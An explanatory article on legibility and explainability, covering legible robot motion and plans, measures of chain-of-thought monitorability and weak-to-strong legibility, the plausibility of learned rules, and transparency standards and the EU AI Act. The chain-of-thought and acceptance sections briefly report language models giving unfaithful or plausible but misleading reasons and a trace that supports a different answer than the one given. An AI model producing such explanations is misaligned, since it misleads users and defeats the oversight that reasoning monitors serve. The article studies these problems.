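Suppose two bottles stand 30 cm apart, 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is to pick up the right-hand one. If every 10 cm counts as one unit, the straight path to that bottle is 6.18 units long. When the hand has moved 20 cm forward along this path, the right bottle is 4.12 units away and the left one 4.47, so the observer gives the right bottle a probability of only 59%.

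Now suppose the hand first swings out to the right until it is level with the right bottle, then goes straight ahead. After the same 20 cm of forward movement, the bottles are 4 and 5 units away and the probability is 73%, so the observer recognises the goal sooner. But this path is 6.5 units long, which makes its predictability score 27% lower, so the observer is less likely to expect it.

The two properties don't always conflict. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the efficient path to one end can't be mistaken for a path to the other.

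### What people inferred from watching

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well it matched, from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came.

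The exaggerated paths were more legible, with a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct ones (p = 0.019). Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The effect was small, since path type accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

The direct paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on average, but not for HERB. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.28 for the human but reports the result as support, so the value is probably a misprint.) When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers, so no single path could have matched what all five expected. One thought the robot's hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

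This is much less of a problem for the experiment than for the formulas, which need the observer's cost function. Stopping a video tests legibility directly, whatever the observer thinks is efficient.

A second experiment showed that the legibility formula fails for highly exaggerated paths. With two objects, the formula gives a path a higher score the more exaggerated it is, without limit. But among 297 people who watched a dot, legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. The researchers then showed another 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

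Legibility also requires deciding what the observer should be able to infer. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people repeatedly meet a robot in a hallway. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled the side on which it would pass than when it signalled its destination, especially if it updated the signal as they moved. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants move smoothly. Their ratings didn't consistently reflect this, so a questionnaire alone could have missed the benefit.

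Some roboticists use a looser definition. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) defines legibility as how accurately an observer can interpret a robot's message, and doesn't require them to do so early. It treats intuitiveness, the perceived ease of understanding the message without instruction, as a separate quality.

### Plans for an observer with a different map

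A robot's plan, such as the order in which it visits rooms, can also be legible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends Dragan's approach to such plans. *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (Persiani, 2022) already lists it as a 2021 workshop paper.

Their simulated observer compares two costs for each possible goal:

R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far

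Suppose the shortest route to room A takes 10 steps, and the robot's first steps lie on such a route. R for room A is then 10/10 = 1. The shortest route to room B takes 8 steps, but the shortest one that begins with the robot's first steps takes 16, so R for room B is 8/16 = 0.5. The observer gives room A the higher probability.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows the surroundings as well as the robot does. In Persiani and Hellström's main example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that the map doesn't show, so an efficient detour around one may look to the commander like a trip to a different room.

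Persiani and Hellström therefore calculate legibility using the robot's estimate of the commander's model of the task, and cost using the robot's own model. In the example, the legible route crosses some of the obstacles, at extra cost, to avoid the other rooms. If the two models differ too much, no route will help, and the robot may have to tell the commander about the obstacles. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that every robot plan has exactly one valid description in the observer's model.

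They tested the method on nine standard planning problems, such as delivering parcels and stacking blocks, with ten versions of each. The program generated up to 200 plans per version and chose the most legible. The results varied widely:

| Problem | Legibility compared with the cheapest plan | Length compared with the cheapest plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel delivery | 3.08 times | 3.21 times |
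| Stacking blocks | 2.44 times | 6.24 times |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 times | 1.26 times |
| Detecting intrusions | No gain | No change |

A robot that takes six times as many steps to make its goal clear would frustrate observers. With a moderate penalty on length, the delivery plans were 1.43 times as legible and only 17% longer. With the heaviest penalty, almost all the gain in legibility disappeared.

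The figures in the table are for observers with complete information. In other runs, the simulated observers missed up to 80% of the actions and their details. For parcel delivery, this cut the gain in legibility from 3.08 to 1.15 times, but for detecting intrusions it produced a small gain where there had been none. None of these observers held a false belief, such as the commander's belief that the way was clear, so the experiment didn't test the rescue example. It also didn't involve any people, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their model captures human judgements of legibility.

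### Readable reasoning with missing steps

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text without help. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would have needed to reach the model's answer.

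Suppose a loan officer asks a model, in English, for the largest new monthly repayment an applicant can take on. The applicant earns £2,000 a month and already repays £500, and the bank caps repayments at 40% of income. The model answers £300. Here are three invented traces, with roughly the scores they would get:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The cap is 40% of £2,000, or £800. The applicant already repays £500, which leaves £300." | 4 | 4 |
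| "I need to see how much room the applicant has left under the cap. It comes to £300." | 4 | 1 |
| "Le plafond est de 40 % de 2 000 £, soit 800 £. Il reste 300 £ après les 500 £ déjà remboursées." | 0 | 4 |

The second trace is pleasant to read but leaves out the whole calculation. The French one has every step, but under the rules it gets no marks for legibility because it is in a different language from the question, even if the officer speaks French. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because developers should notice a sudden change of language. The score therefore partly detects odd behaviour, which is different from measuring what a particular reader understands.

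They score only correct answers to difficult questions. They argue that a model may not need the written steps for easy questions and could add them as an afterthought, and that wrong answers often come with muddled reasoning that reflects a lack of ability.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the traces. To check it, the researchers deliberately damaged good traces. When they put the text into code or an invented language, its legibility score fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed paragraphs, the coverage score fell, but legibility often stayed high. The rater can therefore detect deliberate damage, but models may produce other kinds of illegible text.

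The researchers then scored five models on expert-level science questions, competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Qwen3 235B had the lowest averages, 97.3% for legibility and 95.3% for coverage. The highest averages were 99.9% for legibility, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 99.4% for coverage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating, Qwen3's legibility dropped to 93.6%.

These scores don't measure the share of traces that people would understand. The rater represents a user with a certain level of expertise, but it may follow a passage that the user couldn't, or fill in a missing step without noticing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a trace can skip depend implicitly on the rater's ability. In the circuit trial described earlier, AI judges gave high ratings to explanations that taught people nothing measurable.

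High scores on both scales don't establish faithfulness either, and Emmons and colleagues don't claim that they do. In one of their examples, the trace first gives the correct length for the long side of a right-angled triangle, 5, then replaces it with 2.92 using an invented "Newton's law of triangles". The model still answers 5. The trace gets full marks on both scales because it contains the necessary steps and a person can read them, although its last line supports a different answer. Coverage measures whether the steps are enough to reach the answer, not whether the model used them to reach it.

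### Whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning

A less capable reader is less likely to fill in gaps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use small language models as the readers. They want to know how easily a weaker model can work with a stronger one's trace, either to check it or to learn from it. They start with three measures of efficiency:

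- Length is the number of sentences or tokens (words and pieces of words).
- Redundancy is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, according to a program that compares meanings.
- Backtracking is the number of steps that abandon an earlier approach, often after a word such as "wait". An AI judge counts them. It ranked traces much as human annotators did, but its exact counts often differed from theirs.

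A trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" would score very well on all three. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add transfer utility. They cut a trace off after every third sentence, give each partial trace to a weak model along with the question, and let the model continue to an answer. The main score is the weak model's average accuracy across the cut-off points.

Suppose the weak model gets 20% of questions right after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 80% after three quarters and 100% at the end. The score is the average of these, 60%. If the weak model stays at 10% through the first three quarters of another trace and reaches 100% only at the end, the score is 32.5%. A second score measures how evenly the weak model's first correct answers are spread along the trace, so a model that puts all the useful information in one part of the trace scores low.

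The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in the US law school admission test. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. This selection shows each model's accuracy and its rank among the twelve, where 1 is best and the shortest traces rank first for length:

| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Transfer utility |
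| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The table only partly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B fits that description, and GPT-OSS-20B, second in accuracy at 76%, ranks ninth for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which come next in accuracy, rank first and third. Across all twelve models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is only −0.39. Transfer is more strongly correlated with trace length (0.68), with longer traces helping the weak readers more. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly similar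 after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed broadly similar when they left out every partial trace that already contained the answer.

They also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the small models raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility. Transfer utility's correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. In the logic puzzles, high transfer utility again went with fewer false alarms on planted errors, but not with catching more of them. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They attributed this to missing knowledge, since a small model can recheck a sum but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned.

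### AI readers and human readers

GPT-OSS-120B scores 99.7% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' test and ranks eleventh of twelve on Roytburg and colleagues' measure, transfer utility. The results are compatible because a strong AI model judged how readable the text was in the first test, and a weak one had to use the text in the second. Transfer utility is closer to coverage than to Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale. The French trace about the loan might well help a small model as much as the English one. A developer who reports that a model's reasoning is "legible" ought to say whether readability or transfer utility was measured.

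Neither study tested whether people understood the traces, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility to weak models could differ from legibility to people. Length is likely one reason, because a small model can process a long trace in moments. Traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which all did well on transfer, average between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens and are full of repetition and reversals. A person would need around a quarter of an hour to read one. A loan officer with ten minutes per application would do better with one of Gemma-3-12B's traces, at under 700 tokens, if it contained the steps that mattered.

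The bank could test this by adapting the robot experiment. Officers would read a language model's reasoning about an applicant one sentence at a time and stop as soon as they thought they knew what the model would decide. As with the videos, earlier correct answers would score higher. A comparison group would predict the decision from the applicant's file alone, as in other prediction tests.

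## Plausibility and justifiability: whether people accept an explanation

A loan officer can follow every step of a model's explanation and still not believe it. The explanation would still pass the tests described so far. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat acceptance as a separate quality, which they call plausibility. They tested it by asking people which of two rules they found more convincing.

### Three aspects of interpretability

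Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three aspects:

- Syntactic interpretability is whether a person can understand a model well enough to apply it.
- Epistemic interpretability is how well the model fits what people already know about the subject.
- Pragmatic interpretability is whether the model serves the person's purpose.

Their rule about temperatures on odd- and even-numbered days has high syntactic but low epistemic interpretability. A model that predicts tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and fits experience. But it would disappoint someone who wanted an explanation of the forecast, so its pragmatic interpretability is low.

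Each aspect has a matching term, which Fürnkranz and colleagues define by comparing two models:

| Aspect | Term | Model A has more of it than model B if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic | Comprehensibility | People make fewer mistakes when they apply A to new cases |
| Epistemic | Justifiability | A violates fewer constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge |
| Pragmatic | Plausibility | A user is more likely to accept A |

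These definitions would let the bank rank two models, but they don't set a level at which either model is good enough.

Two rules about cities show how plausibility can differ from justifiability. One predicts a high quality of living if a city hosts many events. The other predicts it if someone has made at least one record in the city and it has at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply, and neither contradicts what people know, since record-making could well go along with a good quality of life. But in an earlier study, people rated the rule about events highly and the rule about records poorly.

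Fürnkranz and colleagues also hold that people can't find a model plausible if it contradicts what they know. This seems too strong, because a good explanation sometimes persuades people that they were wrong. Plausibility also only partly matches pragmatic interpretability. An applicant may fully accept the explanation "your score was too low" but learn nothing useful from it.

### Counting violated constraints

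Of the three terms, justifiability is the easiest to compute. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues proposed a metric for it in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011). Experts first write down what they know as constraints, most often about the direction of an effect. For example, higher charges should never make a telephone customer less likely to leave.

Verbeke (2012), in *Profit driven data mining in massive customer networks*, found a set of learned rules that broke this constraint. Take two customers who are alike except that one paid nothing for international calls and the other paid 10. For some customers who had phoned customer service more than three times, the rules predicted that the one who paid nothing would leave and the one who paid 10 would stay. (Verbeke's own example gives each customer only one such call, but the printed rules need more than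 three.)

To calculate Martens and colleagues' metric, according to Verbeke, one converts the rules into a decision table, looks for violations, and weights them to get a score between zero and one. A simplified version with equal weights is enough for the bank's example. The bank's constraints are that a missed payment or heavy debts can never help an applicant and that a steady job can never hurt. Suppose a new model refuses everyone who missed a payment and treats everyone else as follows:

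| | Steady job | No steady job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No heavy debts | Lend | Lend |
| Heavy debts | Refuse | Lend |

The bank checks the constraint about jobs by comparing applicants who differ only in whether they have a job. There are four such pairs, one for each combination of the other two facts. Debts and missed payments also give four pairs each, which makes 12 in total. In the only pair that violates a constraint, both applicants have heavy debts and no missed payment, and the model refuses only the one with a job. The model satisfies the constraints in 11 of 12 pairs, or 92%.

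Verbeke proposed two other measures, which give this model lower scores. One is the share of possible inputs that aren't involved in any violation. Here two of the eight combinations of facts conflict with each other, so the score is 75%. The other counts actual cases, because some combinations may be very rare. If 20 of every 100 applicants have heavy debts and no missed payment, as in the earlier example, the score is 80%. A bank that sets a minimum score for justifiability therefore also has to specify the formula.

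An algorithm can also enforce such constraints while it learns. In four comparisons on the telephone data, Verbeke found that this lowered one algorithm's average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

All of these scores depend on the constraints being right and complete. A constraint that asthma never lowers a patient's risk would have exposed the misleading pneumonia model that Lipton describes. But the bank's constraint about jobs might be wrong for some applicants, perhaps because most of those with heavy debts and no job are medical students whose parents guarantee the loan. Verbeke accepts that imposing constraints can hide unexpected patterns, and that if a model breaks many of them, the user may need to reconsider the constraints. Constraints can also be missing: if nobody at the bank writes one about postcodes, a network that relies on postcodes can get a perfect score.

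### Whether shorter rules seem more plausible

Researchers have to ask people whether they find an explanation convincing, because plausibility can't be measured by counting. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to know whether people prefer short rules, as the designers of rule-learning algorithms often assume. Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more understandable on a subject they were expected to know (labour) and smaller ones on an unfamiliar subject (contact lenses).

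Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments with 390 people in the US, the UK and Canada, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. Participants compared two rules in 2,056 judgements and rated how relevant a single attribute or condition seemed in another 902. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how dangerous a country's roads are, how good life is in a city, or how well critics rated a film. The researchers chose these subjects so that people could understand the rules but couldn't reliably judge whether they were true.

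Each pair consisted of a short rule and a longer one that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required broad gills, a stalk that was smooth above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. People chose one of five answers, ranging from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other, with no preference in the middle. To take part, they had to pass a quiz that included pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions.

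The first experiment produced 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation that is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule, negative if they tended to prefer the shorter one, and zero if length made no difference.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Kendall's τ | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
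| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People didn't prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and in two they preferred longer ones. The result for mushrooms is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treats all 250 judgements as independent when they concern only ten pairs of rules. A few unusual pairs could account for much of the correlation. The participants also weren't experts, and someone who knows mushrooms might prefer the short rule because smell is a good guide.

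People's judgments also differed slightly from plausibility as Fürnkranz and colleagues define it, which is acceptance in the sense of agreeing that something is "satisfactory or right". Participants were asked which rule seemed more reasonable, probable or believable, and they didn't have to act on their answers.

### Biases that could explain the preference

One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31 and outspoken, and as a student she was deeply concerned with social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of participants chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability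 by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda.

The Linda problem is only loosely comparable to choosing between rules. Its extra detail is part of the claim whose probability people estimate, so it can only make the claim less likely. A rule's extra detail is part of the "if", where it can make the conclusion more likely. For example, adding "and has no steady job" to "if the applicant has heavy debts, they won't repay" can make non-repayment more likely, so preferring a longer rule isn't a fallacy in itself.

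People may also misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, so someone might think that a rule with more conditions covers more cases. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison with extra quiz questions, which included a rule whose conditions couldn't all be true at once. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The harder quiz also removed more people, as the failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Some of the change may therefore be due to who was left, even if the questions corrected no one's reading of "and".

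A third experiment used only the film rules, and participants saw how often each rule was right. One rule predicted that an English-language film would have a bad rating, which was true of 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another made the same prediction only for English-language films released in 2010, which was true of 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, chance alone could easily move the second figure by several points, so the one-point difference is meaningless. Participants preferred rules with higher percentages (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of films behind a percentage had no detectable effect, a pattern psychologists call insensitivity to sample size.

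For quality of living, people also tended to prefer the rule with the more relevant-looking condition (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the rule with the single most relevant attribute (τ = 0.27), but had a slight preference for the rule whose attributes were less relevant on average (τ = −0.11). One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a rule plausible, and a longer rule is more likely to include one. The researchers also used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, but found no significant preference for better-known conditions.

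These results suggest that an applicant might find a letter from the bank more convincing if it gives four reasons rather than one, even if the network used only one of the four.

### What ratings of comprehensibility measure

Researchers also ask for ratings of how comprehensible an explanation is. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a scale that treats comprehensibility only as the absence of complexity, from 1 ("highly complex") through 3 ("somewhat complex") to 5 ("no complexity"). The scale's definition of comprehensibility also mentions similarity to an expert's descriptions, as in Michalski's postulate, but none of the five levels mentions this similarity.

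The explanations came from four AI models that classified images of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Another AI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, rated them. It had separate scales for other qualities, such as whether an explanation mentions things that aren't in the image. Its average ratings for comprehensibility were:

| Form of explanation | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Short list of visible features | 4.99 |
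| Ordinary prose | 4.95 |
| Features with if-then rules | 4.92 |
| Description logic | 3.97 |

Description logic is a formal notation for defining categories, with special symbols for relations such as "is equivalent to". Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues say the scale measures whether an explanation is readable and accessible to non-experts. But the notation scored almost 4 on average, or "strong comprehensibility", even though few people without training in logic could read it. The other three forms scored so close to 5 that the scale barely distinguishes them.

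To validate the AI judge, three researchers rated 192 of the explanations on the same scale, with two researchers rating each one. Their rankings largely agreed with the judge's (a correlation of 0.73), and the scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. This is good evidence that the judge applies the scale much as the researchers do, but not that the scale measures understanding, because nobody had to use an explanation for anything.

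The scale most likely measures how much effort an explanation appears to need. But in several of the experiments described earlier, ratings of trees or explanations poorly predicted how well people learned from them or used them.

A scale that rewards simplicity also can't penalise an explanation for leaving out too much. A letter that says only "Refused: debts" has no complexity and would presumably score 5, although the applicant couldn't tell which debts count or how low they need to be. Kononenko's medical experts objected to explanations for being too short, so they would have disagreed with such a scale.

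### Acceptance and persuasive falsehoods

The main argument for testing acceptance is practical: an explanation can't help a loan officer who doesn't believe it, even if it scores perfectly for faithfulness. Verbeke expects that decision makers will probably discard models that contradict what they know, however accurate the models are. He bases this prediction on earlier work and doesn't test it on users in the thesis, but the medical experts who rejected short rules behaved in much this way.

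An explanation can be convincing but false. If a bank rejects an applicant because of their postcode but tells them the reason was debt, they will probably believe it, because lenders are known to worry about debt. The true reason may seem absurd or unfair to them. A bank that chose explanations by how readily applicants accepted them would therefore keep the false one, and might also get fewer complaints.

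This is a practical problem with language models because they can easily write convincing reasons. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that language models often give plausible but misleading reasons for their answers. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation fits the model's other answers. Training a model to produce explanations that people accept could make the problem worse, because a false reason that sounds right would earn the same reward as a true one.

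Disbelief can also be the right response. An officer who rejects the odd-numbered-days rule still understands it, and a hospital doctor who refused to believe that asthma protects pneumonia patients would have been right to distrust the model. A low acceptance rate may therefore mean that the explanation is bad, the model is bad, or people are mistaken about the subject.

The bank can separate some of these cases by testing whether people accept true explanations *more often* than false ones. Suppose it compares two styles of letter by showing officers ten letters with true reasons and ten with false ones in each style:

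| Style of letter | True reasons accepted | False reasons accepted | Overall acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% |
| Shows the applicant's figures | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% |

The officers accept far more reasons overall when they are written in the polished style. But they accept almost any reason in that style, true or false, while the figures let them catch most of the false ones. To run this test, the bank has to know which reasons are true. This is easy to find out for a small decision tree. For a neural network, the bank would first have to check each reason by altering the inputs, and leave out any letters where the result was unclear.

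## What standards and laws require

A regulator is unlikely to ask the bank to run an experiment like this. Official texts on AI mostly use the term "transparency" for what they require, and an assessor usually checks it by looking at what an organisation has disclosed. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. The paper adds that each set has its own vague definition of transparency.

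### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). It has separate levels for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, each group has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

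*IEEE P7001* describes the draft, which covers loan recommendation systems as well as robots. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. The table gives the drafters' abbreviated levels for robot users, with a possible equivalent for loan officers who use the bank's network.

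| Level | Robot | Bank's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A guide describes how the network treats different kinds of applicant |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | Officers can try out invented applicants on a practice screen |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function explains the last action | A button displays the reasons for the last decision |
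| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function answers questions about other situations | Officers can lower an applicant's debts on a form and see the new decision |

Level 0 means no transparency, and the draft left level 5 undefined for users. The user levels aren't cumulative, so the bank could provide the practice screen without the written guide. For accident investigators, most levels build on the one below. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed and did, level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them.

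An assessor checks whether the property required at each level is "demonstrably present". Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED as an example, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because its maker supplies a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It meets level 1 for the general public because it says it is a robot when it wakes up. It meets level 2 for each of the three expert groups, based on safety documents, a data log and an ethical risk assessment.

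None of this evidence is about what anyone understood. According to the risk assessment, a child might come to believe the bear cares for them, and parents might trust it too much. The manual explains these dangers, but the assessor doesn't have to check whether any parent has read it, and no one asks a child what the bear's announcement means.

The definition is therefore stricter than the test. If the bank's "why" button gives high debts as the reason when the network used the postcode, the information is false and shouldn't meet the definition. But an assessor who only checks that the button gives a reason can't detect this.

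Which levels apply also depends on the group an assessor puts a person in. If a rejected applicant counts as a member of the public, the draft levels for that group apply. As Winfield and colleagues describe them, those levels cover warnings and information about data collection but do not mention reasons for a decision.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling such a system "compliant" without listing its levels would be misleading. They also report that the drafters found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance because they didn't know what people wanted transparency for.

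### Meaningful explanations and explicability

NIST's IR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), comes closer to requiring comprehension. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, who include Broniatowski, propose that a system should:

- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
- provide explanations that the intended recipients can understand (meaningful);
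- correctly reflect in its explanations why it produced an output or how it works (explanation accuracy);
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

The bank's letter about debts would satisfy the first principle and probably the second, but fail the third. The "meaningful" principle concerns particular recipients, so a bank could test a letter on them. But the principles are voluntary, and the report sets no pass mark, such as the share of applicants who must understand a letter.

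ISO and IEC don't specify a test either. Their 2025 technical specification on explainability and interpretability, TS 6254, describes methods that can serve different stakeholders' aims and gives guidance on when to use them in a system's life cycle. It takes that life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI vocabulary from 2022, which defines explainability as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". The earlier ISO/IEC definition for software testers instead referred to a level of understanding, which exists in a person. The 2022 definition also doesn't specify which people a tester should recruit.

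The European Commission's expert group made "explicability" one of four ethical principles in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Explicability calls for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group argues that people can't properly contest a decision without this information. For black boxes, it accepts that other measures may be needed, such as keeping records that let someone trace or audit a decision.

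Explicability is therefore a broader goal than explainability, and a bank could achieve some of it without explaining any particular refusal. In 2020 the same group published a self-assessment checklist with a question on whether organisations continuously survey users about whether they understand the system's decisions. The question concerns comprehension, but a bank that runs such surveys can answer "yes" even if they show that users don't understand the decisions.

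### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. If the bank buys its network from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so both articles are relevant to the bank.

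Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

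Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a loan applicant might learn that the network estimated a 62% chance of repayment, that an officer reviewed the file, and that the bank refused the loan because of recent missed payments.

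Both articles describe an effect on a person's understanding, but neither gives a way to check it. The Act doesn't state how many officers must interpret an output correctly, or who decides whether an explanation was meaningful to an applicant.

A harmonised standard could supply a test. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, a list from the Luxembourg government, includes the transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, among the unfinished ones. According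 to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the transparency standard will contain requirements as well as terminology and guidance, so it could still include a test.

The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13. The guidelines listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* in summer 2026 cover other subjects, such as deciding which systems are high-risk and telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

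The closest thing to a criterion for Article 86 comes from data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of someone who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). It held that giving the person a complex formula wasn't a sufficient explanation, but suggested that telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This resembles the "minimum change" that software can find in the bank's small tree. The ruling applies to the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers a narrower set of automated decisions than Article 86, and it doesn't require anyone to test whether the person understood.

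### When the duties begin

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites the late standards as one reason for the delay. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed. If the transparency standard isn't ready by December 2027, the bank and its supplier will have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means.

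It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The article isn't among the postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could therefore have to argue about whether the bank's network legally counts as high-risk yet.

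The Act will also generally exempt high-risk systems that private companies were already using before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that replaced its network with a different kind of model in 2028 would probably lose the exemption. It is less clear whether monthly retraining would have the same effect.

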